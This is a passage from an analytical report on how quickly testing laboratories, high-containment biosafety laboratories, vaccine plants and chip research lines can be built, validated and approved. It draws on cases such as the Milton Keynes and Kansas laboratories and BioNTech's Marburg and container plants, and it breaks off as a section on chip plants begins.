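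The testing service responded by hiring extra laboratories for six weeks at a cost of £52 million and offering staff longer contracts so that fewer would leave. Most of the spring's volunteers had gone back to their own work. By the end of October the service had spent £1.30 billion on laboratories and machines, against a planned £2.05 billion. The auditors had not yet established why. Late deliveries and openings are an obvious possible cause, but lower prices or changed plans could also explain part of the gap. Over the full financial year the service spent £13.5 billion of its £22.2 billion budget, according to the National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021).

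Reported capacity also grew faster than testing. Britain met its target of capacity for 500,000 tests a day by 31 October, but laboratories were processing about 263,000. Between May and October they used 68% of their reported capacity. Some spare capacity is sensible, and the service recommended running at 85%. The auditors suggest that too little demand or shortages elsewhere, such as in transport or at test sites, could explain the remaining gap.

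The University of Birmingham's laboratory best shows how fast a laboratory can be copied without the urgency of the first month. McNally built it as a small replica of the Milton Keynes laboratory. Officials showed him their plans on 29 July, the university agreed contracts and bought equipment during August, and the laboratory opened on 1 October. It took nine weeks, several times longer than the original, even though it used the same procedure and had one of the same people in charge. It could run 3,800 tests a day and ran about half a million in six months, roughly 70% of capacity.

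Larger sites had longer delays. In December 2020 the service planned to open 15 more Lighthouse Laboratories and two "mega-laboratories" in January. The network's director told the UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2025) that laboratories in Newcastle, Bracknell (Brants Bridge) and Plymouth opened in March 2021. The government's purpose-built Rosalind Franklin Laboratory opened in June.

China got faster at copying laboratories with practice. Huo-Yan laboratories were running in seven cities by early March 2020. In June BGI put up an inflatable one in Beijing, which went into use on 23 June and had 16 air-filled chambers by 28 June. Beijing Municipal Government (2020) puts its capacity at 100,000 tests a day. *Automated equipment boosts virus testing in Shijiazhuang* (Li, 2021) reports that workers in the city set up Huo-Yan laboratories inside a gymnasium in 20 hours in January 2021. Li's figure of up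 to a million samples a day probably depends on pooling, in which one test covers several people's swabs.

A testing room can be built much faster than its staff can learn to use it well. *Laboratory management for large-scale population screening for SARS-CoV-2* reports that a team at a hospital in the same city spent 24 days improving its workflow before it settled on a layout for 30,000 pooled samples a day.

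### Early failures

The first tests at Milton Keynes all failed, according to an insider quoted in *Inside the coronavirus mega-labs* (Lintern, 2020), who said most of the equipment was donated and had to be set up quickly. The site was a store for samples from clinical trials, and when McNally arrived on 27 March, he found nobody with real experience of handling live virus. He and other university microbiologists rewrote the procedures and trained the staff. For five days they practised on about 500 samples a day, which he understood other laboratories had already tested.

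The laboratory qualified by testing those 2,500 or so practice samples, which took five days because the correct results were already available. The Broad Institute did the same with its 100 state samples. A laboratory doing original research is harder to qualify, since it may have no other laboratory's results to compare with its own.

Quality also varied between sites that opened separately. Xie and colleagues describe 97 institutions testing in Hubei Province, the region around Wuhan, with inconsistent sampling, equipment, kits and quality control. Doctors lost confidence in the test, and for two weeks in February national guidelines let them diagnose patients in Hubei from lung scans instead. Xie and colleagues use this to argue for one large standard laboratory, which BGI was selling, but the problem is general. Opening many separate laboratories can increase the number of test results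 while reducing the number that people trust.

### Where the instruments come from

Borrowing explains much of the British speed, but it can't be repeated on that scale. The loans moved machines between laboratories without adding to the country's total. Lenders could spare their machines in March 2020 because lockdown had closed their laboratories, but in a research boom they would be using them. McNally had argued for leaving the machines where they were and letting universities run the tests. He thought Birmingham alone could manage 5,000 a day. As a university scientist he has a stake in the argument, but the laboratory he later built there could reach that figure in an emergency.

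The three sites borrowed an average of more than 130 pieces of equipment each. A thousand similar laboratories would need over 130,000, which would have to be manufactured. *Pandemic preparedness* describes governments competing with one another for instruments and reagents in the spring of 2020. The Lighthouse Laboratories were more vulnerable to shortages because they relied on one company, Thermo Fisher, for their test, their extraction machines and the reagents for both. Many health service laboratories used kits from Roche, so choosing a different maker avoided taking supplies from hospitals. The London Biofoundry, an automated laboratory at Imperial College, instead designed a system that handled 1,000 tests a day and could use reagents from different suppliers. Using a single supplier makes a laboratory easier to copy, but every copy then depends on the same deliveries.

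Instrument makers are set up for a small and steady market. Suppose instruments last ten years and makers produce just enough to replace them, a tenth of the stock each year. If the makers doubled their output, the stock would take ten years to double. If they raised output tenfold, it would take about 13 months. To make the stock a thousand times larger in five years, they would need about 2,000 times their current output. Instruments may not last exactly ten years, and running existing ones day and night would reduce the number needed, but neither would change the order of magnitude much.

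Liquid handlers, plate readers and PCR machines all contain motors, sensors and control electronics, so a shortage of one component can delay several kinds of instrument at once. Instrument makers would also compete for electronics with much larger buyers, including makers of chip-manufacturing tools.

Liquid handlers are among the easier instruments to produce in large numbers. A mass spectrometer, which identifies molecules by their mass, needs a high vacuum and sensitive detectors. A cryo-electron microscope, which images frozen proteins, needs both, as well as a room with very little vibration and specialists to install and align it. The slowest of these deliveries determines how soon a laboratory can be ready. BGI avoided part of this problem because it had a sister company that made extraction machines and sequencers, which few research organisations have.

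### One test repeated, and research

Molloy compares the Lighthouse Laboratories to high-throughput screening, in which drug companies test hundreds of thousands of chemicals a day against one target, such as a type of cancer cell. The 2020 record is a good guide to how fast someone could copy a screening laboratory. The samples are independent, so ten laboratories get through them ten times as fast as one. The steps stay the same for months, and daily control samples show whether the steps still work.

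Most research lacks at least one of these features. Research with high serial depth may also need different reagents, and perhaps another machine, for each round. The testing laboratories found even one such change difficult. Xie and colleagues warn that any change to a running process can cause a backlog of samples, and advise testing changes on a small scale first. In May 2020 the Milton Keynes laboratory invested heavily in a faster kind of PCR that could combine many more tests in one reaction. As far as McNally knows, the laboratory never used it.

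## High-containment laboratories and biosafety certification

The British testing laboratories opened quickly partly because officials let them handle Covid-19 samples at containment level 2. Growing a dangerous virus or infecting animals with it usually requires level 3 or 4 (BSL-3 or BSL-4 in American terms), and laboratories at these levels can take far longer to open. One in Boston took only two and a half years to build but received its first Ebola samples about ten years after builders finished it.

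### Why a sealed room costs more

A BSL-2 laboratory needs controlled access and a limited amount of protective equipment. Requirements rise sharply above that level, according to the US Department of Agriculture Office of Inspector General's *Suitability of the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility's Design* (2026), which examines a new federal laboratory in Kansas. BSL-3 and BSL-4 rooms need self-closing double doors and stronger decontamination equipment. BSL-3 rooms must be airtight in some circumstances, and BSL-4 rooms must always be.

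Fans keep the air pressure inside the laboratory lower than outside, so any leak draws air inwards. Filters clean the air before it leaves, and at the highest level, heat or chemicals sterilise the waste water before it reaches the sewer. Every pipe and cable that passes through a wall needs a seal, and the fans need backups. BSL-4 staff often work in fully enclosed suits with their own air supply. Rooms for infected livestock must also withstand manure, disinfectant and hosing with water at 180°F (82°C).

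At the Scottish prices quoted earlier, fitting out a level 3 laboratory costs about twice as much as fitting out a level 2 laboratory. Larger and more specialised buildings cost much more. The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas cost $1.25 billion for 574,000 square feet, or about $2,180 per square foot ($23,400 per square metre). That is two and a half times the Texas figure of $854 per square foot for new general laboratories.

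The comparison understates the cost of containment, because only 54% of the Kansas building is for BSL-3 or BSL-4 work, according to GAO's *National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility* (2020). If the rest cost the Texas rate, the containment space cost about $3,300 per square foot, nearly four times the rate for a general laboratory. The estimate is rough because the two prices come from different years and the Kansas building has cattle pens, which few BSL-3 laboratories need. Running the Kansas laboratory and its research programme will cost about $200 million a year, so total running costs would exceed the construction cost in a little over six years.

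### Ten years between the building and the first virus

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US government spent heavily on laboratories for dangerous diseases. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paid for 14 containment laboratories on university campuses, according to *GNL In the News* (2026), published by UTMB, the Texas university that runs one of them. Twelve were regional laboratories with BSL-3 rooms. The other two were national laboratories, including the National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories on Boston University's medical campus in the city's South End.

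Boston University had local and state approval for its biosafety laboratory before it had federal approval (Boston University, *Biosafety lab gets go-ahead*). The NIH had to study the environmental effects before agreeing to pay part of the cost. It published a draft study, a supplement and a final version, and considered public comments (NIH, *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories Record of Decision*, 2006). Construction was to start within weeks and finish by August 2008 (Miller, *NIH OKs embattled Boston biolab*). The builders came close to that date, and contractors were adjusting the ventilation that month, according to construction notices from Boston University.

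Meanwhile, people were again questioning whether the laboratory was safe enough for its site. In November 2007 Boston University had to respond to a critical report from the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. In May 2008, while workers were still installing drywall, the NIH announced a panel of outside experts, according to Boston University. Residents also opposed the laboratory in court.

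Boston requires a permit for high-containment work in addition to federal registration. Parts of Boston University's application for a BSL-4 permit date from May 2013 (*Biological Laboratory Safety Permit Application*, 2013) and others from November 2014 (*Biological Laboratory Safety Permit Application*, 2014). The city's health commission gave final approval for BSL-3 and BSL-4 work on 6 December 2017, and the first Ebola samples arrived in August 2018, according to When and Where in Boston's *National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories is built*, a local history page that draws on the city's newspapers.

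Other laboratories in the programme opened much sooner. UTMB says the network has been operating for nearly 20 years, so its first members were working about a decade before Boston received its final approval. The comparison is imperfect because most of them don't do BSL-4 work, but the scale of the opposition in Boston probably explains much of the gap.

### A $1.25 billion laboratory without its main permit

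The Kansas laboratory will replace an ageing animal-disease centre on Plum Island, off New York. A presidential directive called for new laboratories of this kind in 2004. In 2009 the Department of Homeland Security, which was responsible for building the laboratory, chose Manhattan, Kansas, from five candidate sites.

Congress then barred the department from spending construction money until the National Research Council had reviewed the risks of the site. The department's assessment implied a nearly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth disease would escape and cause an outbreak during the laboratory's 50-year life. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* found "several major shortcomings" in it. A second assessment estimated a much lower risk, but the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) still rejected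 parts of its reasoning. KCUR (2012), a public radio station, reported that the project was short of funding and that its cost had reached $1.14 billion.

Designers finished their work in 2012. Construction of the main laboratory began in May 2015, eleven years after the directive, and ended in May 2022. In an announcement carried by HDIAC, a US defence information centre, Homeland Security said it had completed construction and commissioning within budget.

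The Department of Agriculture, which was to run the laboratory, was less satisfied. In May 2023, the month of the ribbon-cutting, it hired outside reviewers to check the commissioning. They found no major problem with the overall design, but they counted 5 failures, 117 inconclusive results and 57 missing items in the records and tests.

A second approval process depends on these records. American law restricts a list of pathogens and toxins called select agents, which had 67 entries in 2020 and includes the foot-and-mouth virus. A laboratory must register before it can hold any of them. It submits an application, the FBI checks its staff, and inspectors visit to confirm that the building works as the commissioning report says. Without an adequate report, the Department of Agriculture could not apply for registration.

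The department took over the laboratory anyway in February 2024, because officials thought this would get the repairs done fastest. A new contractor restarted commissioning in September 2024. By September 2025 it had listed 115 problems, 16 of them serious enough to make the laboratory fail an inspection. They included rooms that did not seal properly and an unreliable air supply, and many of the problems occurred in hundreds of places. The department expects to submit its BSL-3 report in November 2026 and to be registered in spring 2027. There was still no date for BSL-4 when the inspectors reported in July 2026.

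| | Boston | Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Federal decision on the site | February 2006 | 2009 |
| Construction of the laboratory | 2006 to 2008 | May 2015 to May 2022 |
| BSL-2 work | approved March 2012 | began February 2024 |
| BSL-3 work | approved December 2017 | registration expected spring 2027 |
| BSL-4 work | approved December 2017 | no date |
| Finished building to BSL-3 approval | about 9 years | about 5 years, if on time |

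### Containment space that was ready at once

In March 2020 the Department of Agriculture identified research on Covid-19 that it could do in its existing laboratories in Georgia and Iowa, according to GAO. The Kansas laboratory, designed partly for diseases that pass from animals to people, was 91% complete that July. It still could not open without permits and registrations, according to *National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility* (2020), a Homeland Security web page.

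The older laboratories had trained staff, working ventilation and neighbours who were used to them, so the department only had to change what the laboratories worked on. Britain added capacity even faster that month by allowing Covid-19 testing at level 2. This worked only because the testing method was safe enough at that level, so the same approach would not help scientists who need to grow Ebola.

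Expanding an existing laboratory is slower than reusing one. GAO previously found delays of a year or more in getting approval for major changes at registered laboratories, including new rooms. Prefabricated rooms, which a factory builds and tests while workers prepare the site, could shorten construction. In Boston, though, construction took 2.5 of the 12.5 years between the federal decision and the first Ebola samples. Eliminating construction time would have saved at most a fifth of the total, and probably less, because the reviews would have continued.

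### Which delays money could have removed

The pre-pandemic schedule for the Kansas laboratory is the best guide to the unavoidable part of the wait. It allowed two years after construction, with five months for commissioning and 19 for registration and other permits. Officials were already meeting regulators every two weeks to speed up the process. Moving the work from Plum Island would take another eight months. A small BSL-3 laboratory could probably open faster, but a large one is unlikely to open soon after construction ends.

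The actual wait will be about five years, and better planning could have prevented most of the extra three. The agreement between the two departments did not specify whether Homeland Security's commissioning had to meet the standard for registration, and the Department of Agriculture assumed it would. By the time the gap became clear, Homeland Security said its contractor could do no further work.

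Slow contracting added to the delay. Eleven months passed between the outside review and the contract for the new commissioning. The repairs and the second round of commissioning had cost $40.5 million by April 2026, about 3% of the construction budget, so the expense was hardly an obstacle. Over the same period, the department spent an estimated $35.3 million running laboratories it could not use as intended.

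Other parts of the wait are harder to shorten with money. Engineers have to test the ventilation, alarms and seals together, and each repair may mean another test. The Kansas laboratory did this in 2023 during what Successful Farming's *USDA, DHS dedicate agro-defense lab approved in 9/11 aftermath* calls an "operational endurance period". Staff also need training. In May 2026 the laboratory's director was planning to hire 150 people to reach about 400, according to KSAL's *Animal Disease Facility Still Not Fully Operational*. Some of this can overlap with construction if the owner pays people before they have research to do.

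Local consent depends more on the choice of site than on the budget. Kansas competed for its laboratory and committed $105 million in matching funds, plus $35 million for research. Much of the South End fought the one in Boston. A government in a hurry would do well to start with communities that want a laboratory, but their sites are not always safe. Kansas is cattle country, and an escape of foot-and-mouth disease there could be very expensive.

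### Faults that the checks caught

Government Executive's *Panel* (2010) reported that Homeland Security put the economic damage from such an escape at $9 billion to $50 billion, and that the reviewers thought both the risk and the cost could be higher. Taken at face value, a 70% chance of even the smaller loss is an expected cost of $6.3 billion, about five times the price of the laboratory. The second, lower estimate may be more accurate, but Congress was right to ask for a better one before construction, when changing the design or the site was still fairly cheap.

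The commissioning checks in Kansas look just as worthwhile. If regulators had accepted the first report, scientists might have started work on foot-and-mouth disease in rooms with faulty seals. Checks on working laboratories also find problems. In 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs the registration scheme with the Department of Agriculture, stopped research on dangerous pathogens at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, because of lapses in biosafety. A spokesperson said no disease-causing material had turned up outside the authorised areas (Williams, *CDC Shuts Down Army Lab's Disease Research*).

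The process may not have to be this slow. A 2010 executive order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, warned that poorly coordinated inspections by different agencies could make compliance so costly and complicated that it discouraged research. In Boston, three levels of government gave their approvals one after another, and federal reviewers reassessed the risk when the building was almost finished. Settling the question of risk once, before construction, would have kept most of the protection and might have prevented the building from sitting idle for years.

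### New rules in 2025 and 2026

The recent American changes mostly concern experiments, and buildings less so. In September 2025 the NIH began to rewrite its biosafety rules, which date from the 1970s and cover work with modified or synthetic genetic material. It published a draft replacement on 19 August 2026 (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026), which is open for comment until 19 October. The draft would remove some paperwork for low-risk research and extend the rules to all biohazards. These include unmodified organisms that cause human disease, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers*. Some laboratories would therefore get faster approvals, while others might need a review for work that the current rules don't cover.

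A White House policy of 20 July 2026 ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, presents the policy as streamlining oversight without impeding basic research or the development of vaccines and treatments. Critics quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) fear that it will weaken preparation for future outbreaks. A new laboratory would add no capacity for the banned experiments unless someone other than the federal government paid for the work.

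Neither measure would shorten the commissioning that has held up the Kansas laboratory. In January 2024, regulators had proposed adding to that work through a draft rule with new requirements for verifying that registered BSL-3 laboratories work as designed, and for the systems that decontaminate their waste water (Federal Register (2024)).

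## Vaccine plants and the validation of drug manufacturing

Officials who register a high-containment laboratory want proof that the building works. Before a factory can sell a medicine, regulators also want proof that its process makes the same product every time. Testing the finished doses can't replace this proof, because many tests destroy the dose, so manufacturers can use them only on a sample. Finding no bacteria in ten vials tells a manufacturer little about the other hundred thousand. Good manufacturing practice (GMP) is the body of rules that requires the proof, and validation is the work of producing it.

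Vaccine plants are a useful case because in 2020 several governments tried to increase their number as fast as possible, with nearly unlimited budgets.

### What the staff have to prove

Engineers begin with installation qualification, in which they check each machine against its drawings, calibrate its sensors and confirm that it connects to the right pipes and power. In operational qualification they run it across its full range, often with water instead of product, and set off its alarms on purpose. Performance qualification repeats the tests under production conditions, with the plant's own staff, materials and cleaning routine.

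Staff then make full-size batches using the same process they will use for sale. Regulators usually expect at least three in a row to meet every limit the company set in advance. If one fails, staff must find the cause and may have to start the series again. They also store samples and test them at intervals to show how long the product keeps. Inspectors visit the plant, and the regulator decides whether to grant approval.

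According to BioNTech's annual report for 2025, a manufacturer in the European Union needs its own licence from a national authority, and a qualified person must certify each batch before sale. Reviewing a new medicine takes up to 210 days, or 150 if the regulator agrees to a faster review, not counting the time the applicant spends answering questions.

| Step | What sets its duration | Does extra money shorten it? |
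|---|---|---|
| Installation and operational qualification | the number of machines, engineers and faults | yes, until a fault needs a new part |
| Performance qualification | weeks of repeated sampling, for example of purified water | a little |
| Consecutive batches | the length of one batch, plus 14 days for the standard sterility test | a little, if batches can overlap |
| Stability data | the storage time the company wants to claim | no |
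| Inspection and licence | the regulator's timetable | only if the regulator starts earlier |

Stability testing is the strictest of these limits. Under international guidelines, a company normally needs at least six months of data from three batches of a biologic (a medicine made with living cells or their components) that is meant to keep for more than six months. It can launch with a shorter shelf life and extend it later. A company that copies an approved process in a second plant can rely partly on the first plant's data if it shows that the two plants' products match.

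The time needed to make a batch varies greatly by product. Cells that make a protein may need weeks to multiply, and the protein then has to be purified. An mRNA vaccine carries instructions for the body's own cells to make a viral protein, and its mRNA is made by a reaction between enzymes and raw materials that takes hours. The choice of product can therefore affect the schedule more than the budget does.

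### The price of a new plant

Recently announced investments in new biologics plants range from about €150 million to $2 billion. The lower figure is for a small mRNA plant in Rwanda, according to the German Missions in Canada. The higher figure is Regeneron's planned investment in a million-square-foot property in Saratoga Springs, New York, according to BioSpace's *Eli Lilly and Regeneron among 7 companies picked for FDA PreCheck*. Regeneron's plan works out to about $2,000 per square foot, close to the figure for the Kansas animal-disease laboratory. These are rough guides, because companies tend to announce round numbers that may include later expansions.

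The executive order that President Trump signed in May 2025 to speed up American drug manufacturing cited industry estimates that new capacity may take as long as five to ten years. Companies that want lighter regulation have a reason to give long estimates. In 2021, BioNTech planned a faster schedule for an mRNA plant in Singapore, with construction starting that year and the plant opening in 2023. That schedule was never tested because BioNTech instead bought an existing Singapore plant from the Swiss drug company Novartis, according to BioSpace's *BioNTech Starts Shuttering Singapore mRNA Manufacturing Site Amid Pipeline Pivot*.

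### Six months in Marburg

On 17 September 2020, BioNTech, the German company developing a Covid-19 vaccine with Pfizer, agreed to buy a Novartis plant in Marburg, Germany. It had bought a Novartis plant once before. BioNTech planned to make up to 750 million doses a year at Marburg, including 250 million in the first half of 2021 (BioNTech, 2020).

Production had begun by 10 February 2021, less than five months after the signing. BioNTech validated its process and sent data to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in February and March, and the agency approved mRNA production at the site in late March, a little over six months after the decision to buy the plant. The company expected to ship the first doses in April.

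By then BioNTech had raised the planned capacity to a billion doses a year. One batch of mRNA was enough for about eight million doses, so a billion would take 125 batches, or one every three days. The plant had 400 employees, and 200 of them worked shifts around the clock.

The existing building probably saved the most time. It already had a GMP certificate and equipment for making both the active ingredient and the finished mixture. Novartis, which sold the site to BioNTech, had invested more than $109 million in it since 2015, according to Fierce Pharma. A new plant would have taken about two years even on BioNTech's optimistic schedule for Singapore. Marburg also skipped one stage, because partner companies elsewhere put the vaccine into vials.

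Acquiring the staff also saved time, though it is harder to say how much. About 300 people came with the plant, and they already knew how to keep GMP records and work in clean rooms. They had to learn the mRNA process, but BioPharma-Reporter's *BioNTech acquires German manufacturing site to boost COVID-19 vaccine production* (2020) notes that BioNTech had two other German sites making the vaccine for trials. Without the existing staff, BioNTech would have had to recruit and train workers in the months it spent preparing Marburg's first batches.

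Regulators helped in two ways. First, the EMA used "rolling review", assessing data on a vaccine as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. This overlapped steps that usually happen in sequence, without removing any of the batches or tests. The agency began reviewing BioNTech's vaccine on 6 October 2020 and recommended it on 21 December, 76 days later. Second, once the vaccine was authorised, the Marburg plant could be added as a change to the existing authorisation. The EMA assessed data from the plant's first batches while it was already operating, and approved the plant about six weeks after production started.

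More money might have shortened the first five months slightly, for instance by getting equipment delivered sooner. It could have done little to shorten the last six weeks, when the plant had to make its batches and regulators had to read the results.

### Paying before the trial succeeds

When BioNTech signed the Marburg deal, nobody knew whether its vaccine worked. The first results from the large trial came almost eight weeks later, on 9 November. Paying for capacity before a trial succeeds is called building at risk.

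Suppose a plant costs $200 million and takes 12 months to prepare, and the trial will finish in eight months. If the company waits for the result before starting, the plant opens in month 20. If it builds at risk, starting before the result is known, the plant opens in month 12. With a 50% chance that the vaccine works, the expected waste from building at risk is $100 million. That may be too much for a private company to accept in return for opening eight months sooner, but it is well worth it for a government facing thousands of deaths a day.

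Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, backed six main vaccines with a budget that grew to about $18 billion that year. It paid most of the companies to develop their vaccines and prepare large-scale production at the same time. For Pfizer, the government instead promised to buy doses, and the company took the manufacturing risk itself.

American regulators authorised two of the six vaccines in December 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth, from Novavax, in July 2022. They never authorised the AstraZeneca and Sanofi vaccines, although the government had agreed to pay up to $1.2 billion for the first and $2.1 billion for the second. Losses like these are part of the strategy, because the planners backed six vaccines without knowing which would work.

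Even with this money, production started slowly. The Government Accountability Office reported that companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January 2021, about a third of what they had agreed to deliver by the end of March. Representatives of one factory told the auditors that materials that used to arrive within a week were taking 4 to 12 weeks. Officials arranged faster visas for the foreign engineers who had to install and test equipment. They also asked the military to lend 16 people to do quality control at two plants until the plants could hire their own staff.

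### The plant in Baltimore

The worst failure was at an existing plant in Baltimore, run by the contract manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions, which the US government had supported since 2012 as a reserve for pandemics. In June 2020 the government reserved capacity there in a $628 million deal. Emergent used the plant to make the active ingredients for both the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines.

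In March 2021 it emerged that material from the AstraZeneca vaccine had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson vaccine large enough for up to 15 million doses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, inspected the plant in April and found a dirty building, badly trained staff and weak precautions against mixing up the two products. Production stopped for more than three months. The government ended the contract that November. In 2022 a congressional investigation found that almost 400 million doses' worth of vaccine had gone to waste.

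The Baltimore plant had much of what helped Marburg, including a building, equipment and experienced managers. But it was expanding its workforce quickly while learning two new processes, and federal officials had warned in June 2020 that it was short of trained staff. Making both vaccines in one plant used scarce space efficiently but made the contamination possible. Emergent could make batches for months before inspectors had approved the plant, as is normal when building at risk, so a quality problem spoiled a large stock instead of a single batch.

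The plant nominally added hundreds of millions of doses to American capacity, but almost none of that capacity was usable in the months when doses were scarcest. Johnson & Johnson's first doses for the United States came from the Netherlands.

### Plants without a product

Plants that make a successful vaccine can later become surplus. BioNTech's sales fell from €17.3 billion in 2022 to €2.9 billion in 2025. Analysts told DW that the company had built too much capacity during the boom. In May 2026 BioNTech announced plans to leave Marburg, two other German sites and Singapore.

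Liu (2026) reports in *BioNTech to close 3 sites in Germany after failed buyer search* that the closures will affect about 1,800 jobs. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *BioNTech, Almanya ve Singapur'daki üretim tesislerini kapatıyor*, the Marburg plant is due to stop work in early 2028, seven years after its first batch.

These closures might help a rapid expansion of biological research. A company that needed an mRNA plant in late 2026 could presumably get one with equipment and trained people, as BioNTech did in 2020. But few such plants are idle at any time, and the staff will leave. Converting idle plants might supply the first handful of new sites in a boom, and after that companies would have to build new ones.

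### Identical factories in shipping containers

BioNTech has tried to build factories faster by standardising them. Its "BioNTainer" is a set of shipping containers fitted out as an mRNA factory. One unit makes the mRNA and a second turns it into the vaccine mixture, ready to go into vials. The company assembles and equips the units in advance, so that each new site gets the same machines and software.

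The first went to Kigali, Rwanda. DW's *BioNTech builds vaccine factory in Rwanda* reports that when work began there in June 2022, BioNTech expected containers to arrive late that year and production to start 12 to 18 months after that. The first vaccine was therefore due between late 2023 and mid-2024. The plant was to make about 50 million doses a year, a twentieth of Marburg's later capacity.

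The containers arrived in March 2023, only a few months late, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. The rest of the schedule slipped much further. At the inauguration in December 2023, the company planned to finish the buildings and start training staff in 2024, and to begin test production for validation in 2025, according to BioPharma Boardroom's *BioNTech Hits Milestone with mRNA Vaccine Facility in Rwanda* (2023). A later article, Qazini's *Africa’s Vaccine Future Takes Shape in Kigali*, puts pilot production in 2026. Qazini is a small outlet and the article may be out of date, but if it is right, the first test batches will come at least a year and a half after the date originally promised for real production.

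The containers cover only 800 of the plant's 35,000 square metres, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. Builders in Rwanda also had to provide the hall around them, power and water supplies, quality-control laboratories and warehouses. A factory in Germany can copy a container quickly, but those other parts depend on local ground, utilities and contractors.

The second BioNTainer site, in Melbourne, is a test of whether copying a design shortens approval. LabOnline's *BioNTech opens mRNA manufacturing facility at La Trobe* reports that BioNTech announced the site in December 2023, opened it in October 2026 and expects it to be ready for GMP manufacturing by the middle or end of 2027. That would be three and a half to four years from announcement to readiness, about as long as Kigali. Afrigen (2026) reports that the South African company took a similar time, four years, to go from concept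 to a GMP certificate for its own facility in Cape Town. The certificate covers only material for early clinical trials.

| Site | Starting point | Start | Milestone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marburg | working GMP plant with 300 staff | purchase agreement, September 2020 | EMA approval, March 2021 | 6 months |
| Kigali | new site, container units | groundbreaking, June 2022 | pilot production, expected 2026 | 3½ to 4½ years |
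| Melbourne | university campus, container units | announcement, December 2023 | ready for GMP work, expected mid to late 2027 | 3½ to 4 years |
| Cape Town | new facility, no container units | concept, about 2022 | GMP certificate, June 2026 | 4 years, by Afrigen's count |

So far there is no sign that copying the design has shortened approval. Regulators license a particular site, with its own water, staff and records, and a working machine at one site doesn't prove that an identical one works at another. Each site also has a different national regulator. At the Kigali inauguration, one speaker called stronger national regulatory systems "key to the success of this programme", according to Rwanda's Ministry of Health's *African health ministers meet in Kigali to launch BioNTech manufacturing site*.

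This is weak evidence about how fast a determined builder could go, because Covid-19 vaccine sales were collapsing and BioNTech had little commercial reason to hurry. The Kigali project had up to €95 million of European finance, according to MedPath, but some of the grant depended on reaching milestones. In an emergency, a company could train staff before the containers arrived and ask regulators to assess the standard parts only once. Nobody has yet tried this with many identical plants, where standardisation ought to help most.

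Research can also start before validation ends. The Melbourne plant was making materials for researchers when it opened, about eight months or more before it expects to be ready to make medicines for people. An AI-driven research programme could use mRNA from such a plant in cell experiments as soon as it opened, and would have to wait for GMP only for its clinical trials.

### The FDA's PreCheck programme

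The FDA usually assesses a factory when a company applies to sell a drug made there, so the company can spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars before it learns that the agency objects to the layout. Under PreCheck, which the FDA introduced in August 2025, officials look at new factories much earlier.

Mondaq's *FDA PreCheck Pilot Program Launches, Clearing A Smooth Path To Approval* describes the programme's two phases. In the first, while the plant is still under construction, the FDA gives technical advice and reviews the plans. The company puts the details of the plant into a "drug master file", a confidential document that its later applications can cite. In the second, when the company is ready to apply for approval of a drug, the FDA holds meetings and inspections to settle manufacturing problems before they can delay the decision.

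To qualify, a plant must be new, and the company must promise to make products there for at least three years after approval. The FDA also gives priority to companies with manufacturing experience, according to FDA Law Blog's *Who Qualifies for the New FDA PreCheck Pilot Program?*. This preference probably raises the success rate, though experienced companies are also the most likely to manage without help.

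More than 80 companies or sites asked to join the programme in February 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2026), and on 29 June the FDA chose seven. The seven include Regeneron's plant in Saratoga Springs, an Eli Lilly plant in Indiana for active ingredients, and a Fujifilm plant in North Carolina that will grow cells to make biologics. Denali Therapeutics, which was not chosen, had wanted to use the programme for a new plant. Its chief executive called making the drug in-house the "real rate-limiting step" for a treatment that could go on sale in 2027, according to BioSpace.

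As of late 2026, it is too early to measure any time saved, because the FDA picked the seven only a few months ago and all of them were still preparing to operate. At a public meeting in autumn 2025, the industry welcomed the proposal but considered it insufficient.

PreCheck may well save months by moving the assessment of the factory off the critical path, much as rolling review did for the Covid-19 vaccines. It also lowers the chance of finding an expensive problem at the end. It will not shorten construction, the consecutive batches or the stability tests. Because the master file describes one particular factory, PreCheck should help most with the second drug that a company makes there. A company that builds the same factory in another state would need a new file.

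## Research lines for computer chips

A vaccine plant filters its air to keep microbes out of the medicine, but a chip plant needs even cleaner air, because a speck of dust is far larger than a circuit's parts and can ruin the circuit. Fans push filtered air through the cleanroom day and night, workers wear suits that cover almost their whole bodies, and engineers tightly control temperature, humidity and vibration.

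A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. One machine coats the wafer with a thin film, and another uses light to project a pattern onto it (lithography). Other machines etch the pattern into the film, clean the wafer and measure the result. The wafer goes through this cycle dozens of times, and the process for an advanced chip has many hundreds of steps. A process line is the set of machines that can carry out all these steps.

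A production plant repeats one recipe on as many wafers as it can. On a research or prototyping line, engineers keep changing the recipe until it works, so they run fewer wafers and more variants. The line still needs almost every kind of machine that a production plant has, because a wafer that misses a step rarely yields working chips.

Herbert Blaschitz, an executive at the chip-plant builder Exyte, described a large production plant in a talk covered by Semiconductor Digest. It has a 40,000-square-metre cleanroom with 2,000 machines and costs more than $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the building. That leaves about $15 billion, or $7.5 million per machine. Rapidus, a Japanese company building a plant for very advanced chips, had connected just over 200 machines when it made its first test transistors. At the same average price, those machines would cost about $1.5 billion. The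 true cost is probably higher, because even a small line needs at least one of each of the most expensive machines.

The machines for a thousand such lines would cost about $1.5 trillion, not including buildings. For advanced chips, unlike for most biology, money could be a limit as well as time.

### Twenty months in Taiwan, thirty-eight in the United States

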